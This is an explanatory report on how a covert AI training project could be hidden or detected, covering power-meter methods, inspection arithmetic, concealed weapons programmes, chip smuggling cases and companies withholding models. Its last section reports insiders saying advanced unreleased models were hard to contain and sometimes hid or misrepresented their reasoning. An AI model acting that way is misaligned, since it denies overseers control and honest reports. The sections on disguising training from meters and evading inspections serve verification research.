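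Utilities already do something similar. To help find possible cannabis growers, Sacramento's electricity company gave police lists of customers who averaged more than 3.8 kilowatts. A 16-chip site would use seven times that much.

The closest precedent is in British Columbia, where cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year by the early 2010s. Parshall estimates that this took about 4,000 sites, each drawing 20 to 40 kilowatts, about as much as one of the hypothetical training sites. The utility, BC Hydro, installed smart meters and used about 9,000 measuring points on its network to compare the power entering each local line with the power recorded by customers' meters. A gap meant someone was stealing electricity. Theft fell by more than 80 percent.

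BC Hydro's experience is encouraging, but it is an imperfect guide to finding training sites. The utility credits the fall in theft to its smart-meter programme as a whole, and theft had been declining for several years before the line-by-line comparisons began. More importantly, the comparisons reveal only electricity that nobody has paid for. If a training site pays its bills, its consumption appears on both sides of the calculation, so there is no gap. BC Hydro also had a good reason to look, since it was losing about $100 million a year, but a utility has no such reason to investigate a customer who pays.

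### How many doors to knock on

A training site inside a larger business would be difficult to find because it shares a meter with its host. Inspectors might not be able to identify it from electricity data, so they would have to visit premises. Parshall assumes that a site would attract attention if it used more than a fifth of the host's electricity. On that assumption, about 235,000 places in the US are large enough to hide a 16-chip site.

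The number of visits depends on how many sites the project has. At a realistic 40 percent of its top speed, one H100 performs about 5 × 10²² operations (FLOP) in two years, so a 16-chip site performs about 8 × 10²³. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need 124 such sites without losses from distributed training, or about 130 with them. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5, a leading model of 2025, took 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the hidden run would be about 50 percent larger.

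Suppose that inspectors choose a fraction *p* of the 235,000 places at random. Each hidden site has a probability of 1 − *p* of escaping, and the probability that all 130 escape is (1 − *p*)¹³⁰. To find at least one with 95 percent probability, inspectors need to bring this down to 0.05:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/130) ≈ 0.0228

Inspectors would have to visit 2.28 percent of 235,000 places, or about 5,350, over the two years of the run. That is about 2,700 a year. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) makes about 30,000 workplace visits a year, so the task is well within what a government agency can do.

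Parshall chose a two-year run because a project that started later with better chips and methods would overtake a longer one, even under a treaty that slowed progress.

By this calculation, large runs are easier to catch than small ones because they need more sites, and inspectors have to find only one. The table gives Parshall's figures for 16-chip sites and a 95 percent chance of success. The last column gives the figures if inspectors overlook half of the hidden sites they visit.

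| Training run | Hidden sites | Visits per year | Visits per year if half fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 13 | 24,112 | 48,224 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 131 | 2,649 | 5,297 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 1,313 | 267 | 534 |

Random visits are therefore a poor way to enforce the draft treaty's limit. In Rahman's simulator, two small sites are enough for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP. By the same formula, inspectors would need to visit 78 percent of the 235,000 places, or about 91,000 a year, which is three times OSHA's workload. If better algorithms cut the computation needed for a capability from 10²⁶ FLOP today to 10²⁵ in a few years, the number of visits needed to protect against it would rise ninefold.

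Some of the assumptions also favour the inspector. One is that electricity data reveal every site that uses more than a fifth of its host's power. Parshall added the consumption of such sites to real meter records and applied a simple test, which flags any meter whose monthly use rises by 20 percent and stays up for six months. It missed 17 to 26 percent of the sites. These misses would roughly double the number of visits needed. If half of the visits also failed, catching a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take more than 10,000 visits a year, about four times as many as in the basic case but still only a third of the number OSHA makes. Most of these corrections appear in the study's appendices, which Parshall says an AI model wrote, but the visit formula is easy to check by hand.

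Inspectors may also not know what size of site to look for. Parshall estimates that they would need about 6,700 visits a year to cover every size from 16 to 2,048 chips at once.

Whether 95 percent is enough depends on what the project hopes to gain. A standard result about inspections is that a rational actor will cheat if the chance of getting caught is lower than gain ÷ (gain + penalty). A 95 percent chance therefore deters anyone whose gain is less than 19 times the penalty. A developer who expects superintelligence to bring enormous wealth or power might expect to gain more than that. Raising the target to 99 percent would take about 50 percent more visits, but no inspection rate deters somebody who thinks the prize is worth almost any punishment.

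The people involved are another weak point for the hidden project, though perhaps less of one than in MIRI's analysis, which assumed tens of thousands of sites. Parshall expects each 16-chip site to need hands-on repair only about once a year, so one or two full-time technicians could look after 130 of them. The number of sites approaches 34,000 only for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in which every site keeps to the draft treaty's memory limit. Even with 130 sites, electricians, internet providers and the hosts' own staff might notice something unusual, as people often do with electricity theft. When the British energy regulator counted five suppliers' leads on such theft in 2013, 26 percent came from meter readers, 24 percent from tip-offs, police and similar sources, and 8 percent from data analysis.

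Rules about hardware can further improve inspectors' chances of finding a site. Each site has to hold a complete copy of the model, so the treaty's memory limit forces the project to train a smaller model less efficiently. For a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, this raises the number of sites from 131 to 298 and reduces the visits needed from 2,649 to 1,172 a year. With the 4,706 sites in Rahman's slow-connection case, about 75 visits a year would be enough.

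### Meters inside declared data centres

Inspectors also need to know what the chips in declared buildings are doing. A company could claim to be using a data centre only to answer customers' questions while secretly training a new model there. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, October 2026) tested whether a simple electricity meter could expose this.

During training, power use rises and falls about once a second because the chips all calculate at once, then use less power while they exchange results. When a model answers customers, requests arrive at irregular times, so power use has no steady cycle. The training cycle speeds up or slows down as chips heat up or slow down, so the researchers tracked it with a method used in sonar and the search for gravitational waves to follow signals whose frequency drifts. The meter needs to take only two readings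 a second, and inspectors could clamp it onto the incoming cable without trusting any of the company's equipment.

In simulations, the method caught at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with false alarms 1 percent of the time. Checking every five minutes would still produce about three false alarms a day, so the researchers also combined readings over longer periods. They tried eight ways an operator might disguise the training. The most effective evaded up to 73 percent of the five-minute checks, but over a full day the meter still caught at least 87 percent of the disguised runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent per run. In small experiments, getting the same result with the disguise also took from nearly two to more than three times as much compute.

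These are good results for such a cheap instrument, but they come from simulated data centres, and real ones may behave differently. Kimpson and colleagues assumed a beat every 0.7 to 2 seconds, roughly, whereas three small training jobs that Parshall examined repeated only every 10 to 16 seconds. Inspectors would therefore have to look for a wider range of rhythms. Other machines with a regular cycle can also set off the alarm.

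False alarms would be a much bigger problem if inspectors monitored the whole grid for the same rhythm. Parshall's tests detected it at a building's main supply and sometimes further away. But the US has about 200,000 local distribution lines, and one false alarm a day on each would add up to six million a month.

Measuring the amount of computation is harder than recognising training. A meter records energy, but the energy a chip spends on one operation varies with the data and the number format, so the same reading is compatible with very different amounts of work. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), by the same team, uses measurements on Nvidia A100 chips to calculate how much work could be hidden. In the worst case, power readings alone could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 percent of the machine's declared capacity. A less extreme schedule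 still hid at least 41 percent.

With extra checks, including rerunning the declared work under known conditions and comparing the energy used, the limit on hidden work falls sharply to 5.9 percent. A treaty that counts operations would therefore need inspectors with access to the work itself. A meter on the cable would be enough only for a simpler rule, such as a ban on training in a certain building.

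### A private evader and a state

Parshall's figures describe the United States. Other countries would differ in their number of large businesses, working hours and share of smart meters. About 85 percent of American commercial meters can already record use every hour or every 15 minutes, which is all the basic screening requires. The study also leaves out sites that generate their own power, which would not appear in a utility's records. Larger generators leave other traces, such as fuel deliveries and emissions reports, but nobody has yet worked out how small an off-grid site inspectors could find.

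Privacy law may limit the search before technology does. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people against unreasonable searches, and courts apply it more strictly to homes than to businesses. Officials can inspect some businesses with an administrative warrant, which is easier to get than a criminal one. Screening millions of customers who are not suspected of anything would still be controversial, and Sacramento's practice of passing names to police led to a lawsuit.

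The biggest limitation is that the calculations assume nobody has falsified the meter readings. This is reasonable when a government is looking for a private company's project on its own territory. A state hiding its own project may own the utility and control both the records and who sees them. Satellites still work in that case, but aircraft need access to the country's airspace and power monitoring needs the utility's cooperation.

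China's attempt to stop cryptocurrency mining shows that a government that controls the grid can still fail to find hidden computers. In 2021 it banned the mining and ordered officials to look for abnormal electricity use. Researchers at Cambridge estimated that China's share of the world's Bitcoin mining was almost zero that August and 22 percent in September, which they took as a sign of extensive underground mining. Foreign inspectors without access to the grid data would have found it even harder to detect.

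Random visits do not depend on reliable electricity data, but without it inspectors could not narrow down where to go. If they had to choose among all 5.9 million commercial buildings in a country like the US, finding one of 130 sites would take about 67,000 visits a year instead of 2,700. A state would still struggle to hide a very large stock of chips by spreading it across small sites. The 500,000 H100e in the *AI 2040* story would fill more than 31,000 sites of 16 chips, and inspectors would probably find one in fewer than 600 random visits.

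A state with that many chips would therefore have reason to prefer fewer, larger sites, some of them in the range of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e that Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out. Public evidence is thinnest for sites of that size. Koopmanschap and Barten call their treatment of deliberate concealment very uncertain, and they did not model how the US and China would check each other's enforcement. Whether such sites would be found depends partly on what intelligence agencies can do by combining satellites, informants and intercepted messages, which the agencies do not publish.

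## The record of past concealment: weapons programmes and smuggled chips

Intelligence agencies keep their current abilities secret, but much of what they found and missed in earlier decades is now public. Governments have hidden weapons programmes that employed thousands of people, in some cases for ten years or more. The trade in smuggled AI chips is a more recent and closer parallel, because a covert AI project would need the same hardware.

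### Five weapons programmes

| Programme | Approximate size | Hidden from | For how long | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project (US) | 130,000 workers at its peak | The public, Germany, the Soviet Union | 3 years from the public | Soviet spies; the US announced it in 1945 |
| Soviet biological weapons | 30,000 to 60,000 staff | Other members of the treaty that banned them | 16 years | A defector |
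| Iraqi uranium enrichment | Several thousand staff | UN nuclear inspectors, Western governments | 10 years | Defeat in war, then inspectors and defectors |
| Iranian enrichment at Natanz | Room for 50,000 centrifuges | UN nuclear inspectors | 2 years from the start of building | An exile group |
| Iranian enrichment at Fordow | 3,000 centrifuges | UN nuclear inspectors | 3 years | Western intelligence |
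| Syrian reactor | One reactor | UN nuclear inspectors, Israel, the US | 6 years | Photographs from an official's computer |

The Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs at a cost of about $2 billion. The American public learned of it in August 1945, after the bombing of Hiroshima. Even Harry Truman, who had been vice president, got a full briefing only after he became president that April. Germany never found out how far the work had got. Secret British recordings of captured German physicists show that several at first refused to believe the news of the bombing.

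The Soviet Union, however, knew about the British and American bomb work almost from the start. Its agents in Britain reported on British bomb research in 1941. The next year the physicist Georgy Flyorov wrote to Stalin that American and British scientists had stopped publishing about nuclear fission, which suggested that the subject had become secret. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, later gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. The first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, was nearly a copy of it.

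The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and then greatly expanded its work on them, partly inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The treaty did not provide for inspections. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. American officials suspected a weapons accident, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found that plausible for years. The West learned the programme's real extent only after October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain.

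Iraq began its secret enrichment programme after Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981. Part of the work took place at Tuwaitha, a site that inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visited regularly. The inspectors were there to check only the material Iraq had declared, so they did not search the other buildings. One of Iraq's methods used large electromagnets, as the Manhattan Project had. Western analysts considered this method obsolete, so few were looking for it. American planners had two nuclear sites on their target list when the Gulf War began in January 1991, but inspectors found more than 20 after Iraq's defeat.

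Iran hid its enrichment work from the IAEA for about 18 years, starting in 1985, and used designs and parts from the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. An exile opposition group revealed the underground plant at Natanz in August 2002, before it was running. American, British and French agencies found the smaller plant at Fordow, built inside a mountain, and watched it for some time. The three countries' leaders made it public in September 2009, days after Iran had admitted its existence to the IAEA.

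Syria built its reactor in the eastern desert with North Korean help, starting in about 2001. Israeli intelligence obtained photographs of the inside in early 2007, and Israel bombed the building that September.

A programme's size had little to do with how long it stayed secret. The full extent of the Soviet programme, the largest of those hidden in breach of an agreement, stayed secret for 16 years, while Syria's single reactor stayed secret for six. A closed society and a treaty without inspectors helped the Soviet Union hide its programme.

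### Defectors, spies and purchases

Insiders supplied the decisive information about several of these programmes. American analysts had noticed the Syrian building on satellite images but couldn't tell what it was for, because an ordinary-looking shell covered the reactor. The photographs showed them that it was a reactor. In Iraq, an engineer who defected in 1991 described the electromagnetic method, which told inspectors what equipment to look for. They soon photographed trucks carrying it away from a military base while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots.

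Even inspectors with a right to go almost anywhere needed this kind of help. They had been working in Iraq for four years when Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, defected in August 1995. The Iraqi government then handed over a large store of documents that the inspectors had not found, including details of an attempt, just before the war, to make a bomb quickly from reactor fuel.

Purchases also reveal programmes, because few countries make everything they need. In March 1990 British customs officers seized electrical components for nuclear detonators on their way to Iraq. In 2003 American and European officials stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, which gave up its nuclear programme two months later. A North Korean trading company's purchases reportedly drew attention to its dealings with Syria years before anyone identified the reactor. Such records are good evidence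 that a government is trying to build something but reveal little about how far it has got; the 1990 seizure, for example, did not lead anyone to the 20 sites.

Human sources can also be wrong or dishonest. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an Iraqi exile code-named Curveball described mobile biological weapons laboratories that did not exist, and the American government used his story in its public case for war. Western agencies had underestimated Iraq's weapons programmes in 1991, but this time they overestimated them.

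It is uncertain how well spying through human sources would work against a hidden AI project. Mulligan (2026), in *Espionage in Our AI Future*, warns that the officers who recruit agents may fail to recognise important information about AI when they hear it. Any officer would report news about terrorism or the Chinese military, but a remark about neural networks or chip-making machines might mean nothing to them. Mulligan, a former CIA officer now at RAND, proposes basic AI training for all such officers. He adds that many people who work on AI have doubts about it, and that some might talk to a foreign government because they fear the technology more than they fear the rival country.

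Mulligan expects other changes that would help a state hide something. AI can search camera footage for signs that an employee is meeting a foreign agent. It also makes it easier to invent a convincing source, complete with documents, so another Curveball would be harder to catch. The article gives one former officer's opinion of what agencies should do, with little evidence of what they are doing.

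Cash rewards might bring in more informants. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes paying people who report export violations. Its model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which has paid informants more than $2.2 billion since 2011. Each informant receives 10 to 30 percent of the penalty, so their information led to penalties of between $7 billion and $22 billion. Rewards should work better against smugglers than against a foreign state, whose employees would have to leave the country to collect them safely.

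### Programmes missing from the record

The table can include only programmes that came to light, which biases any lesson drawn from it. Suppose that every hidden programme had a 10 percent chance of discovery each year. Finding one would take ten years on average. But after 15 years a fifth of the programmes would still be secret, and the discovered ones would have taken only about six years to find on average. Anyone who looked only at the discovered programmes would think that detection was much faster than it was.

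Some discoveries also depended on events unrelated to detection. Inspectors got into Iraq because Iraq had invaded Kuwait and lost the war that followed. Without that war, its programme might have continued for years. South Africa built six nuclear weapons and then dismantled them. Foreign governments had strong suspicions, but South Africa's president confirmed the arsenal only in 1993.

Few nuclear programmes are probably still missing from the record. Most states that build a bomb eventually test it or let others know they have it, since a secret weapon doesn't deter anyone. Archives have also opened after wars and changes of government. Biological programmes are easier to miss because they need no such test and can share buildings with ordinary medical research.

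An AI project is more like the biological case because it can share a building with ordinary computing and doesn't need a visible test. Others would probably notice the results if it succeeded, but by then it might be too late to respond.

### Estimating how many chips were smuggled

People who study chip smuggling also see only the cases that have been discovered, but they try to estimate the rest. The US has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In April 2026, the research group Epoch AI published a median estimate that computing power equivalent to 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips had been smuggled through 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3 percent of the world's compute.

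Epoch AI made this estimate in two ways. The first starts with chips that went missing outside China. Indictments and press investigations describe cases that add up to nearly 300,000 H100e. The researchers reduced this figure to account for allegations that may be false and chips that may never have arrived, then scaled it up to account for undetected cases. The second starts with the market inside China, where selling the chips is legal. The researchers multiplied the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells in a year, then added chips that buyers imported without a middleman.

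| Method | Median (H100e) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Chips missing outside China | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Chips on sale inside China | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

Both methods depend on guesses. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed 38 to 150 sellers, each moving about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. The most important guess for the missing chips is that investigators and journalists have noticed about a quarter of the total, or plausibly 10 to 80 percent. Epoch AI based this partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. At 25 percent, a total of 530,000 H100e implies that roughly 130,000 of those reported really reached China. If only 10 percent of cases had surfaced, the same 130,000 would imply a total of 1.3 million, and at 80 percent, about 165,000.

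The direct evidence is also concentrated in a few cases. Two companies, the American server maker Super Micro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, account for about nine-tenths of the alleged total. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors say employees diverted servers worth $2.5 billion, but the indictment explicitly traces only $510 million worth to China. Other passages suggest prosecutors believe at least half arrived there.

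Earlier estimates are similar. CNAS estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Its researchers had found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, with stock suggesting about 100,000 H100s in all. Epoch AI estimates 169,000 chips for the same year. The agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the estimates were independent, because Epoch AI took much of its model of the Chinese market from CNAS, and both groups relied on many of the same press reports.

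Nvidia called smuggling "a drop in the bucket" after restricted chips were found in the network of the state-owned company China Telecom, according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. That is a fair description of smuggled chips' 3 percent share of the world's compute, but they would make up a third of China's, and that share matters more to anyone trying to limit what China can build.

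Chinese companies also rent chips in other countries. Epoch AI leaves these chips out because renting them is generally legal. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes them and puts China's total at about 2.8 million H100e, with a 90 percent range from 1.8 to 4.8 million. Rented chips would be much less useful for a covert project than smuggled ones, because their owners could cut off remote access and inspectors in the host country could find the building that houses them.

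### DeepSeek's chips

The Chinese company DeepSeek is the best-known alleged user of smuggled chips. In February 2026 an unnamed senior American official said DeepSeek had trained its next model on Blackwells, Nvidia's most advanced chips, which US rules bar from export to China. According to Deccan Herald, the official thought the chips were probably in DeepSeek's data centre in Inner Mongolia, in northern China. The official did not say how DeepSeek had obtained them or how the government knew.

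Two months earlier, Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) had reported that the chips were first installed in data centres in countries where Nvidia could legally sell them. After the chips passed an inspection there, the installations were reportedly taken apart and shipped to China. Both accounts rest on unnamed sources, and neither gives the number of chips.

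If the official was right, the case resembles Syria's reactor. Satellites can find a large data centre, but the building looks the same whichever chips are inside. The government probably had another source, perhaps an informant or an intercepted message. Even so, it apparently found out only after DeepSeek had done the training.

The route also shows that a single inspection proves little, since the chips can leave the next day. CNAS recommends software that lets a chip's owner periodically prove that the chip is not in China. Regulators could make such proof a condition of importing the chips.

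### Megaspeed

The Megaspeed case shows how hard it can be to count chips even when officials know which company to look at. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that the company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. Megaspeed rented many of them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. In late 2025 Nvidia audited Megaspeed at the US government's request and found about 86,000 chips. Two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited told reporters or officials that they did not have Megaspeed's servers.

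The fate of the other 50,000 is disputed. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said it had counted every one. Nvidia has not published how many it found in those warehouses. Megaspeed denies smuggling. Epoch AI had included the missing chips among the alleged cases, where they made up about 111,000 H100e of its total of nearly 300,000, so that total would fall by more than a third if Nvidia is right.

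The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department opened an inquiry into Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. The next month Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American and Singaporean officials visited the company and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive. The Justice Department later took over a criminal investigation.

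The case became a political scandal in November 2026, when it emerged that Jensen Huang had been in a relationship with Alice Huang, who is not related to him. Some American officials suspect her of links to Chinese intelligence. Reuters could not verify the espionage allegations, which the Chinese government rejects. Singapore's police found too little evidence to show that she had committed offences over server purchases, but gave a warning for knowingly providing inaccurate information.

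Congress questioned Jensen Huang twice in the first week of December. In a prepared statement for a House interview on 1 December, Huang said that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. *'Troubling and potentially telling'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that, according to the senior Democrat on one of the committees, Huang had accepted by the end of 11 hours that some Nvidia chips had reached China. According to the Republican majority, Huang did not know or could not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, or what checks Nvidia had made on the company.

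Two days later, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Until then, he had said for years that there was no evidence of diversion. He also maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls. The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, was also concerned about rented chips, citing reports of Chinese developers using advanced chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

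On 8 December prosecutors officially linked Megaspeed to smuggling, apparently for the first time. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) announced charges against Shuwei Shao, a Chinese national accused of conspiring with Ruei-Tsang Chang and Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro. Prosecutors had charged Chang and Liaw in March. Shao allegedly paid for servers on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers and arranged the servers' shipment to China (Oreskovic, *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*, 2026). The charges do not accuse Nvidia or Jensen Huang of direct involvement, and no court has yet tested them.

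If the charges are true, some of the chips in the Super Micro case may have been meant for Megaspeed's customers. Epoch AI had treated the two cases as separate because Megaspeed's known suppliers were Nvidia and a server maker other than Super Micro. An overlap would lower the total of known allegations.

Other evidence points to a higher total. Two people who know Alice Huang told The Information that she had helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China through Chinese companies, according to Grunewald. That would be about half of Epoch AI's median estimate for all chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025, though it is unclear how many of them are already counted in other cases. China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026) reports that prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people in August, including a senior Nvidia manager, over 130 servers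 containing Nvidia's B300 chips.

### Why the smugglers succeeded

Smugglers faced little enforcement for most of this period. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls, had about $55 million a year for enforcement. CNAS estimates that smugglers probably made $140 million in profit from just three cases. The bureau's enforcement budget had fallen in real terms even as the government gave the bureau new responsibilities, including the controls on AI chips.

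The rules were also unclear. In May 2025 the government stopped enforcing a rule requiring American companies to get a licence to sell chips to Chinese firms abroad, and did not say whether the licence requirement still applied. It did not issue guidance confirming the requirement until a year later. *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026), from FDD, a think tank that favours stricter controls, concludes that American companies may have sold large numbers of chips through this gap, but gives no figure. The guidance is less of an admission than the title suggests, though it did let companies keep using chips they had already bought without a licence.

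Inspections were easy to defeat when inspectors only looked at the machines. Prosecutors say Shao's alleged partners set up replica servers for American inspectors after the real ones had gone to China (The Korea Times, *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China*, 2026). The inspectors would have been more likely to notice if they had switched on a sample of machines and checked their serial numbers against the maker's records.

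A simple comparison of purchases with electricity supply might also have raised suspicion. According to Grunewald, a Bangkok company called OBON reportedly received at least $2.5 billion worth of servers. The servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, and all of Thailand has only a few hundred. In many of the known cases, a little-known company orders far more chips than it has any obvious use for. Investigators of nuclear programmes have long looked for purchases that don't fit the buyer's stated business, and the method seems to work at least as well for chips.

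The amount of smuggling so far is therefore a poor guide to what would happen under an agreement like the one in *AI 2040*, with auditors in the chip factories and both governments trying to find missing chips. But it does show that a large diversion is possible. Hundreds of thousands of chips probably reached China while the US government was trying, though not very hard, to keep them out.

### Where a state's hoard would differ

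The smuggling estimates also show that outsiders can measure hidden compute, but only roughly. The top of Epoch AI's interval is 5.5 times the bottom. By Larsen's rule of thumb, a hidden project with the lowest amount of compute in that interval would take nearly four times as long as one with the highest.

A state's secret hoard would be even harder to measure. Smugglers advertise to find buyers, and researchers can count the advertisements, but a government collecting chips for its own use would not need to sell them. Half of Epoch AI's method would then be useless, and the other half would depend on noticing that chips had gone missing in transit. On the other hand, the smuggled chips now in China are spread among many owners, most of whom want to use them for business. A covert project would have to buy or seize those chips and move them, and each owner would know they had gone.

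### Chips compared with bombs

Fissile material, the plutonium or enriched uranium in a nuclear weapon, keeps almost indefinitely. Plutonium-239 takes 24,000 years to lose half its atoms, so a state could hide a few kilograms in a vault for decades and still have enough for a bomb. AI chips become outdated much faster. Epoch AI counts an A100, Nvidia's leading chip of 2020, as about a third of an H100, and a B200, which reached customers about five years later, as more than two. Matching one B200 would therefore take about seven A100s, each of which would need electricity.

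Electricity use gives inspectors only limited help in finding hidden chips. At about one kilowatt each, including cooling, 660,000 H100e would draw several hundred megawatts, far too much to hide in one ordinary building. But Chinese companies can run smuggled chips openly in data centres that also contain legal ones. Inspectors can identify a secret site by its power use only if they know all the other sites, so an agreement would have to begin with a complete count.

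Nuclear work also leaves traces that computing does not. Particles of enriched uranium can stay on walls and equipment for years. In 2003 IAEA inspectors wiped surfaces at Iranian sites and found highly enriched uranium that Iran had not declared. But once an operator has erased a server's disks, an inspector may be unable to tell whether the server trained a forbidden model a month earlier.

AI may also reduce the number of potential informants. Pasechnik was one of tens of thousands of people who knew something about the Soviet programme. If AI systems did most of a covert project's research, the project might need only a small scientific staff. The technicians who repaired its servers might not know what the servers were computing. The supply chain and the site would still involve many people, so intelligence from human sources would be weaker but still useful.

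By Larsen's rule, a hidden project like the one in *AI 2040* would need about 14 years. Outsiders would have a good chance of finding it before it finished, since they exposed Iraq's programme, Syria's reactor and both Iranian plants within ten years. However, the Soviet programme and Iran's enrichment work as a whole stayed hidden for 16 years or more. The shortest time in Larsen's range for the AI project is six years, which is how long the Syrian reactor stayed hidden. If the project stole a good model and finished in two or three years, outsiders might learn of it too late to stop it. In the Megaspeed case, American investigators needed about two years to get from their first suspicions to an indictment.

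Theft would also help an AI project more than it helped the Soviet bomb project. Fuchs gave the Soviets a design in 1945, but they still had to build reactors and produce plutonium, and did not test a bomb until 1949. A stolen AI model is already finished, and the thief needs only enough chips to run it. Because models are easy to copy, there is also a limit to what a government could achieve by destroying a site it had found. Israel ended the Syrian project by bombing its reactor, because the reactor existed in only one place. Bombing a secret data centre would destroy the chips, a serious loss, but its owners could already have a copy of the model elsewhere.

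## What companies hold and do not release

A company can keep its best model unreleased and run it in publicly known data centres, because even an exact count of the chips would not show how capable the model is. A developer whose methods need half as much compute as a rival's can get as much from 100,000 chips as the rival gets from 200,000, and their data centres may look the same.

Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, point out that a model can become far more capable when it has more compute to work on each problem. A company can give its own researchers more of this compute than it gives its customers. An electricity meter like the one Kimpson and colleagues tested could reveal a training run, but not whether the new model was better than the last one.

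Regulators are in much the same position as other outsiders. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes their problem as circular, because they need information to oversee internal systems but can get it only through oversight.

### Why a company might keep its best model

*AI Behind Closed Doors*, a primer from Apollo Research (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), starts with an economic reason for a company to keep a model to itself. AI researchers are an AI company's scarcest and most valuable workers. A model that could do their job might give a company with a few hundred researchers the equivalent of tens of millions, who could all work on the next model. Income from selling access to the model might be small compared with the value of that work.

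The primer's other argument is that competition discourages release. If better AI speeds up AI research, the leading company will keep getting further ahead, so it has good reason not to help others catch up. Releasing a model would help them, because rivals could buy access and use it in their own research. Keeping quiet about its progress may also help the leader, because competitors who don't know how far behind they are may not try as hard to catch up.

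Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 industry researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. By their broadest count, 17 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve advanced coding and research models for internal use. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer about what companies would do with a model that could speed up AI research, ten expected it to stay internal, four expected a public release, and six thought it would depend on the company or the circumstances.

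Twelve interviewees mentioned the advantage over competitors, and ten mentioned the shortage of compute. One suggested that $100,000 of compute might do research that would otherwise cost $1 million in salaries. At that ratio, a company would make more by selling the compute only if customers paid over ten times its cost.

The most common opposing argument was that AI companies need money. A startup founder said these companies have to raise another $20 billion every year and need growing revenue to persuade investors. Seven interviewees said the government might intervene, and one of them expected the FBI to raid the company. The sample was small and not random (25 of the 182 people invited took part), so the reasons interviewees gave are more informative than the percentages.

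A company can also sell models while withholding its best one. One PhD student expected developers to train a large model, keep it private, and use its outputs to train cheaper models for sale. Their revenue would continue to grow.

### Accounts from inside Anthropic and OpenAI

By November 2026, staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were arguing about whether to withhold models from release. The Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen people familiar with the debates. They said that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe the companies can release them safely. They also said that the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning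 or gave a misleading account of it.

Some insiders thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Another option under discussion was to keep future frontier models inside the companies and let customers use them only through products for particular fields, such as science.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements, which could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The company said its responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of models, and that it may slow down or hold back even when this is costly. It had already delayed part of the training of a recent model to allow for more security. Neither company disputed in its reply that the stronger models exist.

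More than two dozen sources is a lot for a story like this, and employees are well placed to know what their colleagues are arguing about. The size of the gap is much less certain, because "far more powerful" could mean many things and the article gives no test scores. Some employees also have reasons to exaggerate the models' power, either to build support for a pause or to raise the value of their shares.

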